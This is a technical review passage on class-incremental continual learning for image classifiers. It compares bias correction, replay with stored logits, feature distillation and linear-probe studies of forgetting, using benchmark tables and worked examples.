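Imbalanced training data biases the trained classifier's weights towards the new classes. On CIFAR-100 with five tasks of twenty classes and 2,000 stored images, the last task has 500 images for each new class and 25 for each old one. Training on an image moves its own class's weight vector towards the image's features and the other vectors away from them, so each new vector is moved towards its class's features twenty times as often as each old one. In a network trained with both stored images and distillation, Zhao and colleagues found that the vectors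 were about equal in length after the first task, but that the new ones were much longer after every later task. Distillation does little to prevent this, because its softmax output stays the same when all the old classes' scores rise or fall by the same amount.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy came from the last layer. They froze the backbone after the final task and retrained only the last layer on all the training data, including the old classes. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 60.9%, so the backbone had retained far more information than the original classifier could use.

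Retraining on all the data is not an option in practice, so their method, bias correction (BiC), learns two numbers instead. It leaves the old logits alone and changes the new ones to

α · z_k + β

with the same α and β for every new class. To fit them, BiC freezes the network and minimises cross-entropy on a small balanced set of images that it kept out of training. The images must be unseen because the network has already fitted the stored ones, whose features occupy too narrow a region to represent their class. Holding images back has a price, though. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 51.2% when Wu and colleagues held back 40% of the stored images instead of 10%.

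Weight alignment (WA), from Zhao and colleagues, needs no held-out images. After training, it multiplies every new weight vector by

γ = (mean length of old vectors) / (mean length of new vectors)

If the mean lengths are 1.0 and 1.6, γ is 0.625. A cat photograph that scored 4 for "cat" and 5 for "ship" now scores 4 and 3.1, so it is classified correctly. A ship photograph that scored 4 and 9 now scores 4 and 5.6 and is still classified as a ship. Forcing all the vectors to equal length during training gave a final accuracy of only 46.0%, against 59.2% for WA. The proposed explanation is that the constraint pushes the bias into the backbone, where it is harder to correct.

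Both papers tested distillation with and without a correction, on five tasks of CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images.

| Accuracy after the last task (%) | Wu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images only | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| Stored images and distillation | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| Stored images and correction | – | 50.8 (WA) |
| Stored images, distillation and correction | 56.7 (BiC) | 59.2 (WA) |

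Distillation adds 8.4 points with WA but almost nothing without a correction. It improved the ranking of the old classes relative to one another, but this could not help while the new classes scored above all of them. This is good evidence that distillation still helps when examples are stored, and it explains why a simple comparison with and without distillation can miss the benefit.

The corrections matter more as the number of classes grows. On 1,000 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks, with 20,000 stored images, iCaRL's top five guesses included the correct class 44.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for BiC, 81.1% for WA and 89.1% for joint training. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, iCaRL, BiC and WA were within three points of each other.

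### Dark Experience Replay

iCaRL, BiC and WA all need to know when a task ends, because that is when they save the teacher. Buzzega and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when the data change gradually. Their Dark Experience Replay (DER) has no saved network at all. When an image enters the buffer, DER stores the logits z that the network gave it at that moment, and later training minimises

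loss on the current images + α · mean of ‖ z − h(x) ‖² over buffer images

where h(x) is the network's current logits for the stored image. Ten numbers per image replace a second copy of the network.

Matching logits directly also penalizes a shift of every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose DER stored a cat photograph with logits of 5 for cat and 2 for dog, and the network now gives 2 and −1. LwF's distillation loss is still at its minimum, because the difference between the two logits has not changed, but DER's penalty is 3² + 3² = 18.

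Reservoir sampling fills the buffer, which holds M images. Once the buffer is full, the N-th image of the stream replaces a randomly chosen stored image with probability M/N. Every image so far has therefore had the same chance of being in the buffer, and the procedure doesn't require knowing where one task ends or how long the stream will be.

As a result, DER's targets come from the network at many points in training. In the CIFAR-10 sequence, cats belong to the second task and ships to the fifth. When iCaRL trains on ships, its target for a stored cat image comes from the network saved after the fourth task. By then the network had also trained on deer, dogs, frogs and horses and had lost some of its ability to recognize cats. DER still uses the target it recorded during the second task. However, the network may have been only half-trained at that moment, so some of DER's targets are poor,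 and later updates don't improve them.

Buzzega and colleagues found that these early targets did no harm and argue that they help. Their closest comparison is with function distance regularisation (FDR), an earlier method that also stores past outputs but records them at the end of each task. With 200 stored images, FDR reached 30.9% accuracy on split CIFAR-10 and DER reached 61.9%. The timing of the recording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because FDR got worse with more stored images, falling to 19.7% with 5,120.

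Buzzega et al. also added random noise to the weights of the trained networks. The training loss rose less for DER than for FDR or plain replay, so DER had settled in a flatter region of the loss, where later changes to the weights should do less damage. They then trained new networks from scratch on each method's buffer. DER's buffer gave the best accuracy, especially when it was small, so the stored logits seem to carry information that the labels do not.

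DER++ adds a cross-entropy loss on the labels of stored images, with its own weight β, to guard against bad targets. A ship photograph stored just after the fifth task begins has logits from a network that still tends to predict frogs and horses, and without the label DER would keep training the network to match those logits.

### The 2020 comparison and its revision

The table gives final accuracy on split CIFAR-10. The 2020 figures come from Buzzega and colleagues. The 2023 column comes from the doctoral thesis of Boschini (2023), who co-wrote the DER paper. The thesis, *Rehearsal-Based Methods for Continual Learning*, repeats the comparison with new figures for plain replay and iCaRL.

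| Accuracy (%) | 200 stored, 2020 | 200 stored, 2023 | 500 stored, 2020 | 5,120 stored, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.79 | 48.33 | 57.74 | 82.47 |
| iCaRL | 49.02 | 60.58 | 47.55 | 55.07 |
| DER | 61.93 | 61.93 | 70.51 | 83.81 |
| DER++ | 64.88 | 64.88 | 72.70 | 85.24 |

In the 2020 results, DER beat plain replay by 17 points with 200 stored images (20 per class), but by little more than one point with 5,120. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 5,120 images is only about 26 per class, and DER still led by 9 points. Stored logits seem to help more with a couple of dozen images per class than with hundreds.

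After the revision, iCaRL with 200 stored images is about level with DER on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same buffer, one image per class, it reaches 14.7%, against 11.9% for DER and 11.0% for DER++. Boschini credits herding, which guarantees every class a place in the buffer, whereas reservoir sampling can leave some classes out. A larger buffer helps iCaRL little on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy with 5,120 images is 63.5%, against 85.2% for DER++. On Tiny-ImageNet the same increase more than doubles iCaRL's accuracy, to 31.6%, but DER++ reaches 39.0%.

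### Stronger replay without distillation

Some of DER's lead over plain replay came from a weak replay baseline. The same thesis improved replay step by step on split CIFAR-10, with 200 stored images and no distillation. Replay scored 24.1% when it repeated the stored images with their original crops and flips. Drawing new random crops and flips at each repetition raised this to 44.8%. Adding a BiC layer, a decaying learning rate and better rules for which images to keep raised it to 59.2%, less than three points below DER. With 500 stored images, the improved replay trailed DER by eight points.

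A further comparison used CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes. ER-ACE is plain replay, except that the loss on new images covers only the new classes, so those images no longer push down the logits of old classes. GDumb fills a buffer from the stream and trains a new network on the buffer alone.

| Accuracy after the last task (%) | 500 stored | 2,000 stored |
|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 9.98 | 20.66 |
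| Plain replay | 22.10 | 38.58 |
| ER-ACE | 38.75 | 49.72 |
| iCaRL | 46.52 | 49.82 |
| DER | 36.60 | 51.89 |
| DER++ | 38.25 | 53.63 |
| X-DER | 49.93 | 59.14 |
| Joint training | 70.44 | 70.44 |

ER-ACE, which has no distillation, matches DER++ with 500 stored images and trails it by four points with 2,000. A small change to the loss can therefore produce most of DER++'s advantage over plain replay on this benchmark.

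The GDumb figures measure the accuracy reached by training on the stored images alone, and they vary too much between studies to support a single estimate of the value of storage. *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) reports 48.7% for GDumb on the same split with 2,000 images, against 54.7% for replay with a BiC layer. Its networks had only 118,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than Boschini's ResNet-18, and other training choices may also have differed.

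X-DER, the thesis's extension of DER, addresses two faults. The first is that the logits stored for a cat image contain no useful information about classes that arrived later. X-DER therefore adds the network's current scores for those classes to the stored logits, scaled down so that none exceeds the score of the correct class. Without this update, accuracy with 500 stored images drops from 49.9% to 42.7%. The second fault is bias toward the newest classes. After five tasks, DER++ assigned 59% of the old images it misclassified to the newest ten classes. X-DER uses the same restricted loss as ER-ACE and also trains the outputs reserved for future classes before those classes arrive.

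Distillation with stored images can also do worse than storage alone. On a sequence of 71 tasks, *Batch Model Consolidation* (2023) reports 41.4% for plain replay, 29.3% for ER-ACE, 23.4% for iCaRL, 19.4% for DER++ and 5.6% for DER, compared with 70.4% for its own method. Researchers have less reason to tune competing methods than their own, which may account for some of the gap. Tuning is a weaker explanation for the order of the competing methods, which is consistent with the harm that distillation did to iCaRL's classifier over fifty tasks.

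### Since 2020

X-DER has surpassed the best 2020 accuracies for replay with distillation, but the older methods are still used as baselines. Implementation can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. On split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, Boschini reports 24.1% for plain replay in one chapter and 48.3% in another, a wider gap than the one between plain replay and DER++.

*Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), which studies classes that arrive in batches of varying size, describes the same imbalance between old and new weights in networks trained with replay or distillation. It also finds that WA's factor γ is unreliable when a batch contains few new classes, because γ depends on the mean length of the new weight vectors. With m new classes, the variance of that mean is roughly σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single length, so an estimate from two classes has about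 ten times the variance of one from twenty. A single unusually long vector can then make WA shrink the new scores too far. The paper proposes applying only part of the correction, using a factor η that runs from 0 (new weights unchanged) to 1 (full WA).

BiC may have a similar difficulty. On a hundred ImageNet classes in twenty tasks of five, with 2,000 stored images, Boschini measured 13.0% accuracy for BiC and 14.6% for plain replay. By the last task, BiC has about two held-out images per class for fitting α and β.

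## LUCIR, PODNet and the distillation of internal features

Output distillation constrains a network only through the scores it gives the old classes. Each score depends on the features only through w_k · f(x). ResNet-18 has 512 features, so ten old classes constrain f(x) in at most ten directions. The features can move in the other 502 directions without changing any old score, but the network may later need some of those directions to tell old classes from new ones.

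If the class weights can change too, the features have even more freedom to change without affecting the scores. Suppose w_cat = (1, 0), w_dog = (0, 1) and a cat photograph has features (1, 0). Rotating all three vectors by 90 degrees leaves both scores unchanged. This would be harmless if the features of every image rotated exactly with the weights, but the penalty covers only the training images, most of which show new classes, so the features of other cat photographs may not rotate by the same amount. Feature distillation limits this freedom by comparing f(x) itself, or the outputs of earlier layers, with those of the saved network.

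### LUCIR

Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019) introduced LUCIR, called UCIR in some papers, in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*. The method combines feature distillation with two measures against the bias towards new classes.

The first measure is a cosine classifier. It drops the biases and scores each class by the cosine of the angle between w_k and f(x):

p_k = exp(η · cos(w_k, f(x))) / Σ_j exp(η · cos(w_j, f(x)))

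The length of a weight vector no longer matters, so new classes cannot score higher just because their vectors are longer. The network learns the scale η, which it needs because cosines only range from −1 to 1. With ten classes and η = 1, a cosine of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other nine would give the correct class a probability of only 45%.

The second part, the less-forget constraint, freezes the old class vectors and penalises any change in the direction of the features:

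less-forget loss = 1 − cos(f_old(x), f(x))

Here f_old is the saved backbone. If an image's features go from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the loss is zero, because only the vector's length has changed. If they go to (4, 3), the loss is 0.04.

The third part applies only to stored images of old classes. It requires the cosine for the correct class to exceed that of each of the two highest-scoring new classes by a margin of 0.5:

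margin loss = Σ_k max(0.5 − cos(w_correct, f(x)) + cos(w_k, f(x)), 0)

If a stored cat photograph has cosines of 0.7 for cat, 0.4 for ship and 0.1 for truck, ship adds 0.2 to the loss even though the classifier already labels the photograph correctly, and truck adds nothing.

Hou and colleagues trained on half the classes first, added the rest in equal steps, and stored 20 images per old class. After ten steps on CIFAR-100, LUCIR's final accuracy was more than 6 points higher than that of iCaRL with its nearest-mean rule. On the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the gap was more than 13 points. When the second half of CIFAR-100 arrived in a single step, LUCIR's trained classifier reached 62.34%, compared with 60.21% for a nearest-mean rule on the same features. In iCaRL, the trained classifier reached 51.80% and the nearest-mean rule 59.13%, so LUCIR had removed much of the classifier's bias.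 Each of LUCIR's three parts improved accuracy when added one at a time.

### PODNet

LUCIR's feature penalty applies only to the final features. Douillard, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *PODNet*, also constrained the layers before them. A convolutional layer outputs a set of channels, each of which is a grid of activations showing how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. Comparing old and new grids cell by cell is very strict, because it penalises a pattern for moving even slightly. PODNet instead sums each grid along its rows and along its columns, and compares the sums. For one channel Z with row index h and column index w, the loss is

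Σ_h (Σ_w Z_old − Σ_w Z_new)² + Σ_w (Σ_h Z_old − Σ_h Z_new)²

Suppose the old network's map has 4, 0 in the top row and 0, 4 in the bottom row. The table gives the loss for three possible new maps.

| New map (top row / bottom row) | Cell by cell | Row and column sums (PODNet) | Sum of the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 / 4, 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4 / 0, 0 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 8, 0 / 0, 8 | 32 | 64 | 64 |

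The first change moves the activations to the opposite diagonal, which leaves every row and column sum at 4. PODNet does not penalise it, while a cell-by-cell loss penalises it more than either of the other changes. The second change moves everything into the top row, which PODNet penalises and a whole-map sum does not. Larger maps can change in many more ways without affecting their row and column sums. An 8 × 8 map has 64 activations but only 15 independent row and column sums, which leaves 49 independent directions of change.

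PODNet squares each activation before summing and scales the resulting vector to length one, so changes of sign or overall scale also have no effect. A second term penalises the squared distance between the old and new final features, again scaled to length one.

Douillard and colleagues multiply both terms by √(classes seen so far / classes in the current task) and credit the idea to Hou and colleagues. But the formula in the LUCIR paper is √(new classes / old classes). With fifty old classes and five new ones, PODNet's factor is 3.3 and LUCIR's is 0.32. As old classes accumulate, PODNet's factor therefore strengthens distillation, while LUCIR's weakens it.

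PODNet also gives each class ten classifier vectors instead of one. The class's score is an average of their cosines with f(x), with more weight on the closest vectors. If the features of cats drift, some of the ten vectors may still be near them. Going from one vector to ten raised accuracy by about one point.

The main experiments tested much longer sequences than earlier work had. They began with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and added the other 50 in as many as 50 steps of one class each, using a ResNet-32 and 20 stored images per class. The table gives average incremental accuracy over three class orders.

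| Average incremental accuracy (%) | 50 steps of 1 | 25 steps of 2 | 10 steps of 5 | 5 steps of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 44.20 | 50.60 | 53.78 | 58.08 |
| BiC | 47.09 | 48.96 | 53.21 | 56.86 |
| LUCIR | 49.30 | 57.57 | 61.22 | 64.01 |
| PODNet, trained classifier | 57.98 | 60.72 | 63.19 | 64.83 |
| PODNet, nearest mean | 61.40 | 62.71 | 64.03 | 64.48 |

PODNet barely improved on LUCIR with five steps but led by 9 to 12 points with fifty. The fifty-step result for the nearest-mean classifier is less certain. Kang, Park and Han (2022), in *Class-Incremental Learning by Knowledge Distillation with Adaptive Feature Consolidation*, reran PODNet's official code and got 56.78% instead of 61.40%, although their result for the trained classifier was almost the same as the original. They also got 59.76% from GDumb, which uses only the stored images. That is higher than either of their PODNet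 results, though GDumb's accuracy has varied widely between studies.

The choice of pooling had a large effect. The next table compares versions of the penalty on intermediate layers, with fifty steps and the trained classifier.

| Average incremental accuracy (%) | Without the penalty on final features | With it |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate penalty | 40.76 | 52.98 |
| Cell by cell | 40.81 | 52.34 |
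| Sum over channels | 50.34 | 54.64 |
| Sum of the whole map | 53.87 | 55.95 |
| Row sums only | 57.51 | 57.51 |
| Column sums only | 57.50 | 57.50 |
| Row and column sums | 57.64 | 57.98 |

Either set of sums alone gives nearly the full benefit. The cell-by-cell result is odd, because a strong enough penalty of that kind would freeze the backbone, and freezing tends to work fairly well after a large first task. Douillard and colleagues tuned every version on validation data, but 40.81% still looks more like a problem with the weighting or the optimisation than a fair measure of how well strict matching works.

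### The cost of holding features still

Critics of feature distillation argue that it comes too close to freezing the backbone. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, tested this criticism by training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The network learned 500 classes first and then five batches of 100, with 20 stored images per old class. After each stage, they trained a linear probe on the full training data for all 1,000 classes.

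For LUCIR, PODNet and three other methods, the probe's accuracy hardly changed from the first stage to the last, so their features were about as useful after six stages as after the first. By comparison, accuracy rose almost linearly for a backbone trained jointly on 500, 600 and eventually 1,000 classes. The penalties did prevent damage, since probe accuracy fell sharply after the first stage for iCaRL and for plain sequential training with stored images. The only method whose features improved adds a new backbone for every task and keeps the old ones frozen.

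With Kang and colleagues' AFC, accuracy on every batch stayed almost flat throughout. LUCIR's features improved slightly on each new batch during training on that batch, then lost most of the gain when the next one arrived.

Starting with half the classes favors a network that changes little afterward, which affects how to read the PODNet results. Douillard and colleagues also varied the size of the first task, adding all later classes one at a time. With fifty classes first, PODNet's trained classifier led LUCIR's by 8.7 points (57.98% against 49.30%). With ten first, it led by only 1.7 (44.95% against 43.25%). Much of PODNet's advantage in long sequences therefore depends on a good backbone from the first task.

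*PASS++* (2024) reports a similar problem with a fully frozen backbone. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, a nearest-mean classifier on the frozen features did well on old classes but poorly on each new batch. New classes overlapped with old ones and with each other in the frozen features.

Strict matching can still do well if the initial features are broad enough. In *Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning via Incremental Representation*, Huang, An and colleagues (2024) stored no images and used a single penalty on the distance between old and new features. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean feature. To widen the feature space, they trained on rotated or blended copies of the images as extra classes. They report accuracy comparable to that of more elaborate methods that also store no images.

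### Weighting channels by importance

If only some features matter to the old classes, the penalty can hold those and release the rest. AFC, short for adaptive feature consolidation, estimates which ones matter from the gradient of the loss. If channel c changes from Z_c to Z′_c, the loss on old data changes by approximately

⟨∂loss/∂Z_c, Z′_c − Z_c⟩

This cannot exceed the size of the gradient times the size of the change. Kang and colleagues therefore measure each channel's importance as the average squared size of its gradient, and use it to weight the penalty:

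I_c = mean of ‖∂loss/∂Z_c‖² over images

penalty = Σ_c (I_c / average importance in the layer) · ‖Z′_c − Z_c‖²

If one of two channels has an importance of 3 and the other 1, their weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the loss penalizes the same change three times as heavily in the first. Estimating importance takes one extra pass through the data at the end of each task. The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it becomes less reliable as the features move further from their earlier values.

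AFC's trained classifier averaged 62.18% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with fifty steps, about four points above PODNet's. On 100 ImageNet classes with fifty steps, it averaged 72.08%, compared with 62.48% for PODNet.

The evidence that the weights themselves cause the gain is weak. Kang and colleagues list 40.81% for uniform weights, which would mean the weighting adds 21 points. But that figure and the nearest-mean figure beside it are identical, to two decimal places, to PODNet's results for cell-by-cell matching, so the comparison was evidently not a rerun of AFC with its weights switched off. Other differences in the training could explain part of the gap.

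*S2IL* (2025), which proposes preserving the spatial structure of features instead, argues that AFC's importance values often level off at 1, which turns the method into plain squared-distance matching. Its evidence is a plot of average importance in the last convolutional layer, but AFC divides by the layer's average, so the average over channels is 1 by construction, even when individual channels differ widely. Kim and Han's results are stronger evidence that AFC restricts learning, since its features were among the most static they tested. Bohyung Han co-wrote both that study and the AFC paper.

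### Allowing a linear change

Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, let the features change as long as a linear map can recover the old ones. Their loss is

‖A f(x) − f_old(x)‖

The network learns the matrix A along with the backbone, and A starts from random values at each new task. Gu and colleagues call this backward feature projection (BFP), because A projects the new features back onto the old ones.

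A linear classifier can still separate the old classes afterwards. Suppose a vector w and a threshold b separated cats from dogs in the old features, so that w · f_old(x) is above b for cats and below it for dogs. If A f(x) matches f_old(x), then

w · f_old(x) = w · A f(x) = (Aᵀw) · f(x)

and the vector Aᵀw separates them in the new features with the same threshold.

A also leaves room for new classes. Suppose the old network separated cats from dogs along the first of two features and gave every ship and truck roughly (0, 0). The new network can send ships to (0, 1) and trucks to (0, −1). If A keeps the first feature and deletes the second, the loss stays at zero, whereas direct matching would penalise both changes. Real networks have many spare directions. In a jointly trained ResNet-18, Gu and colleagues found that about 80 of the 512 directions were enough to classify all hundred CIFAR-100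 classes.

The guarantee holds only for images on which the loss is close to zero. The old classifier's weight vector w also has to become Aᵀw, which the network must learn from stored images. The old features could shrink almost to nothing and A could magnify them back, which would leave them separable in principle but sensitive to small disturbances.

The experiments added BFP to DER++ and compared it with direct matching of the final features, which is BFP with A fixed to the identity. All tasks were the same size, so no method had the advantage of a large first task.

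| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-100, 500 stored | CIFAR-100, 2,000 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 4,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 65.41 | 38.88 | 52.74 | 41.24 |
| DER++ and direct matching | 68.44 | 43.81 | 56.56 | 42.40 |
| DER++ and BFP | 72.21 | 47.45 | 57.91 | 43.40 |

Direct matching alone helps in every column, and on CIFAR-100 it accounts for more than half of BFP's total gain. The linear map A adds between 1.0 and 3.8 points. Replacing it with a small non-linear network did no better.

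Gu and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much the features changed during each task. CKA compares how two networks arrange the same images in feature space, ignoring rotation and overall scale. Direct matching kept the features of both old and new classes similar, while DER++ on its own kept neither similar. BFP kept the old classes' features similar and let the new classes' features change, as intended.

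### Matching distributions

All the losses so far compare the two networks' features for the same image. Another option is to compare the whole set of features that each network gives a batch of images. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamic Representations via An Optimally-Weighted Maximum Mean Discrepancy Optimization Framework*, did this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let a and a′ be features from the old network, b and b′ features from the new one, and k a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. Then

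MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b′)]

where E is an average over pairs. With a suitable kernel it is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. The method, OWMMD, adds this loss to DER++ at each of five layers of a ResNet-18 and computes it on stored images.

The MMD compares distributions of features without tracking which image produced which vector. If the new network gave cat photographs the old features of dogs and vice versa, in equal numbers, the MMD would still be zero. Only the labels and stored logits in DER++ prevent this swap.

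OWMMD also learns a weight for each layer, normalised so that the weights sum to one. Shallow layers gained weight over the sequence, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that basic features such as edges matter most for retention. A simpler explanation is that the network can reduce the total loss most easily by shifting weight to the layers with the smallest discrepancy. Early layers usually change least, so they would gain weight whether or not they mattered most.

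With 500 stored images, OWMMD raised DER++ from 72.70% to 75.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.37% to 41.75% on CIFAR-100, but only from 18.90% to 19.18% on Tiny-ImageNet. Little of this gain comes from matching distributions. When Huang and colleagues replaced MMD with squared distance on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 75.23%, a difference smaller than either standard deviation (0.75 and 0.94). Without the learned weights, squared distance scored slightly higher than MMD, 75.12% against 74.69%.

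### What each loss permits

The table shows how each loss treats four changes to the final features. In the third change, the images' features gain a component along a direction that the old network did not use.

| Loss | Scale all features equally | Rotate all features | Use a new direction | Exchange features between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCIR | free | penalised | penalised | penalised |
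| PODNet | free | penalised | penalised | penalised |
| AFC | free | penalised by channel | cheap in unimportant channels | penalised |
| BFP | free | free | free | penalised |
| MMD | penalised | penalised | penalised | free |

AFC ignores scale because it divides each feature map by its norm before comparing the old and new models. MMD constrains scale more than LUCIR does, but it doesn't match features image by image. Relation-based distillation, which Co2L uses, is looser than LUCIR in another way, because it preserves only how similar the images in a batch are to one another.

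## Linear-probe experiments on how much of the representation is forgotten

After training on new classes, a network can fail on old ones even if the features they need are still present, whereas feature distillation assumes that those features are damaged. Suppose the old classifier uses the first feature to detect whiskers and the second to detect a beak. If later training swaps the two positions, the classifier mistakes cats for birds, but a new classifier fitted to the swapped features would be as accurate as the old one was. Output accuracy doesn't show whether the features have moved or vanished, but a linear probe can, because it is a new classifier fitted to the current features.

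### Small losses under a probe

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) define representation forgetting as the drop in a task's probe accuracy between the end of training on that task and some later point. They measured it on several task sequences. One was ImageNet followed by indoor scenes, bird species and flowers. Others were CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, MiniImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) in 20, and all of ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels in 200 tasks of five classes.

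The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Every method reached about 82% on the first task right after learning it.

| Accuracy after ten tasks (%) | Task 1, own output | Task 1, probe | All tasks, own output | All tasks, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.8 | 64.8 | 35.5 | 70.8 |
| LwF | 36.2 | 70.1 | 47.7 | 73.4 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 52.1 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 75.7 |
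| Replay, 20 images per class | 61.3 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Fine-tuning lost 61 points of output accuracy on the first task, but a linear probe on its final features scored only about 17 points below the original 82%. Averaged over all tasks, LwF beat fine-tuning by 12 points in output accuracy but by less than three in probe accuracy, so it mostly protected the match between features and classifier.

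Results on ImageNet were similar. A VGG network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.6% to 50.9% after fine-tuning on birds, and to 63.6% with LwF. Linear probes on the features of these two networks reached 64.5% and 67.2%, respectively.

Fine-tuning also did well with the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which pulls together the features of same-class images and pushes apart those of different classes. SupCon fine-tuning had no protection against forgetting, yet its probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.0% over all tasks, slightly above LwF's. In the 200-task sequence, ordinary fine-tuning caught up with LwF on the first task's probe, and SupCon overtook replay with five images per class.

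Output accuracy can also hide the effect of network size. Making the ResNet-18 four times as wide barely changed fine-tuning's output accuracy on the first task (20.8% against 21.2%) but raised its linear-probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%.

These experiments are task-incremental. Each probe only had to separate the classes of one task, so the results don't show whether the features also separated classes from different tasks, such as cats and cows. Davari and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the class-incremental case to later work.

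### How much of the gain survives

A probe accuracy of 65% on the first task does not show that the network remembers anything from that task. Networks learn edges, textures and shapes from almost any set of photographs, and a probe can use those to sort images of classes that the network has never seen. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compare the loss with what training on the task had added. If r(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, the relative forgetting of task j after n more tasks is

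rF(n, j) = [r(j, j) − r(j + n, j)] / [r(j, j) − r(j − 1, j)]

The numerator is the usual loss, and the denominator is the gain from training on task j. Here is an example with invented figures for the sixth task of a sequence, where each task has five classes and chance accuracy is 20%.

| Accuracy on task 6 (%) | Before task 6 | Right after | At the end | Loss | Gain | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
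| Own output | 20 | 86 | 24 | 62 | 66 | 94% |
| Probe | 70 | 86 | 72 | 14 | 16 | 88% |

In percentage points, accuracy falls more than four times as much at the output as under the probe, but both lose nearly all the gain from training on task 6. The probe's final accuracy is 72%, and it was already 70% before the network saw any images from task 6.

Hess and colleagues split MiniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes, trained a ResNet-18 on 19 of them and kept the last for testing. They compared relative forgetting, the share of the gain from learning a task that is later lost, under a linear probe and at the network's output. For all but the first few tasks, it was at least as high under the probe as at the output, and almost all of the gain was lost by both measures. For the early tasks, especially the first, the probe's relative forgetting levelled off after one or two more tasks, while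 the output's kept rising.

The first task differs because the network that precedes it has random weights. Its gain includes all the general features, and every later task teaches those again. To check this explanation, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. This network cannot remember anything specific to the missing task, so any lead that the full network has over it must come from having trained on that task:

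lead on task j = probe accuracy of the full network − probe accuracy of the network that skipped task j

For task 6, the lead was 13.2 points right after training on the task and 1.0 point at the end of the sequence, with a standard error of 1.0. Across tasks 2 to 9, the lead started between 11.9 and 16.5 points and ended between 0.2 and 2.3. All eight final leads are positive, so the representation probably retains a little of what it learned from each task, but most of these leads are about the size of their standard errors.

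In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks without stored images and tracked the average features of each task's classes. Shortly after a task ended, those averages had almost no component left in the directions that separate the current classes. In this respect, they resembled the averages of classes the network had not yet been trained on.

The two probing studies agree on the facts more than their conclusions suggest. Davari and colleagues found that the final features are often still good enough for the old task, and Hess and colleagues found that, for most tasks, training on the old task is not the reason. Their conclusions also differ because the main CIFAR-100 and 200-task comparisons in Davari and colleagues' 2022 paper follow the first task, where the largest share of what was learned survives. The first finding is enough for someone who can collect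 old images again and refit a classifier, but the second matters more for distillation, which is meant to keep what the network learned from a particular task.

### A network that cannot forget

If the lost features were useful only for their own tasks, losing them would do little harm to performance on other tasks. Hess and colleagues tested this by running plain fine-tuning and saving a copy of the backbone after every task. They then evaluated the copies as an ensemble, training a single probe on the concatenated features of all of them, so that no earlier features were lost.

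They then measured knowledge accumulation, which is the rise in probe accuracy from random weights to the end of the sequence on the task that no network had trained on. The table also includes four methods for reducing forgetting. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) penalises changes to important weights, much as EWC does. PackNet reserves a separate subset of the weights for each task.

| Probe accuracy | On each task right after learning it (%) | Gain on the unseen task (points) |
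|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| MAS | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| LwF | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

The ensemble gained almost twelve points more than fine-tuning, though both learned from the same images in the same order. Part of the advantage could come from the ensemble's longer feature vector, but the advantage remained when Hess and colleagues compressed that vector to the size of a single network's. Forgetting features therefore reduces a network's general ability as well as its accuracy on old tasks.

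LwF closed about 60% of the gap between fine-tuning and the ensemble, and it learned new tasks nearly as well as fine-tuning did. It was also the only one of replay, MAS and LwF that kept a lead on the left-out task. General features alone could not produce this lead, so LwF preserved something specific to that task. This is better evidence that distillation protects features than the three-point lead in the CIFAR-100 table. MAS and replay forgot less than fine-tuning in relative terms, but they had learned less to begin with. PackNet forgot nothing, but the features it kept were of little use for other tasks, probably because each task had its own set of weights.

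The comparison used one simple version of each method and, for LwF and MAS, the penalty strength that the original papers recommended, so the exact ranking could change with tuning.

The same paper tested SupCon and a self-supervised loss, which learns without labels. Models trained with either loss forgot most of what each task had added, and ensembles of their saved copies again did better. Probe accuracy was lower with SupCon than with ordinary fine-tuning, the reverse of the 2022 result. The training schedule may explain part of the difference, since the 2023 runs trained for 500 epochs on the first task and 100 on each later one, while the 2022 CIFAR-100 runs used 50 on every task.

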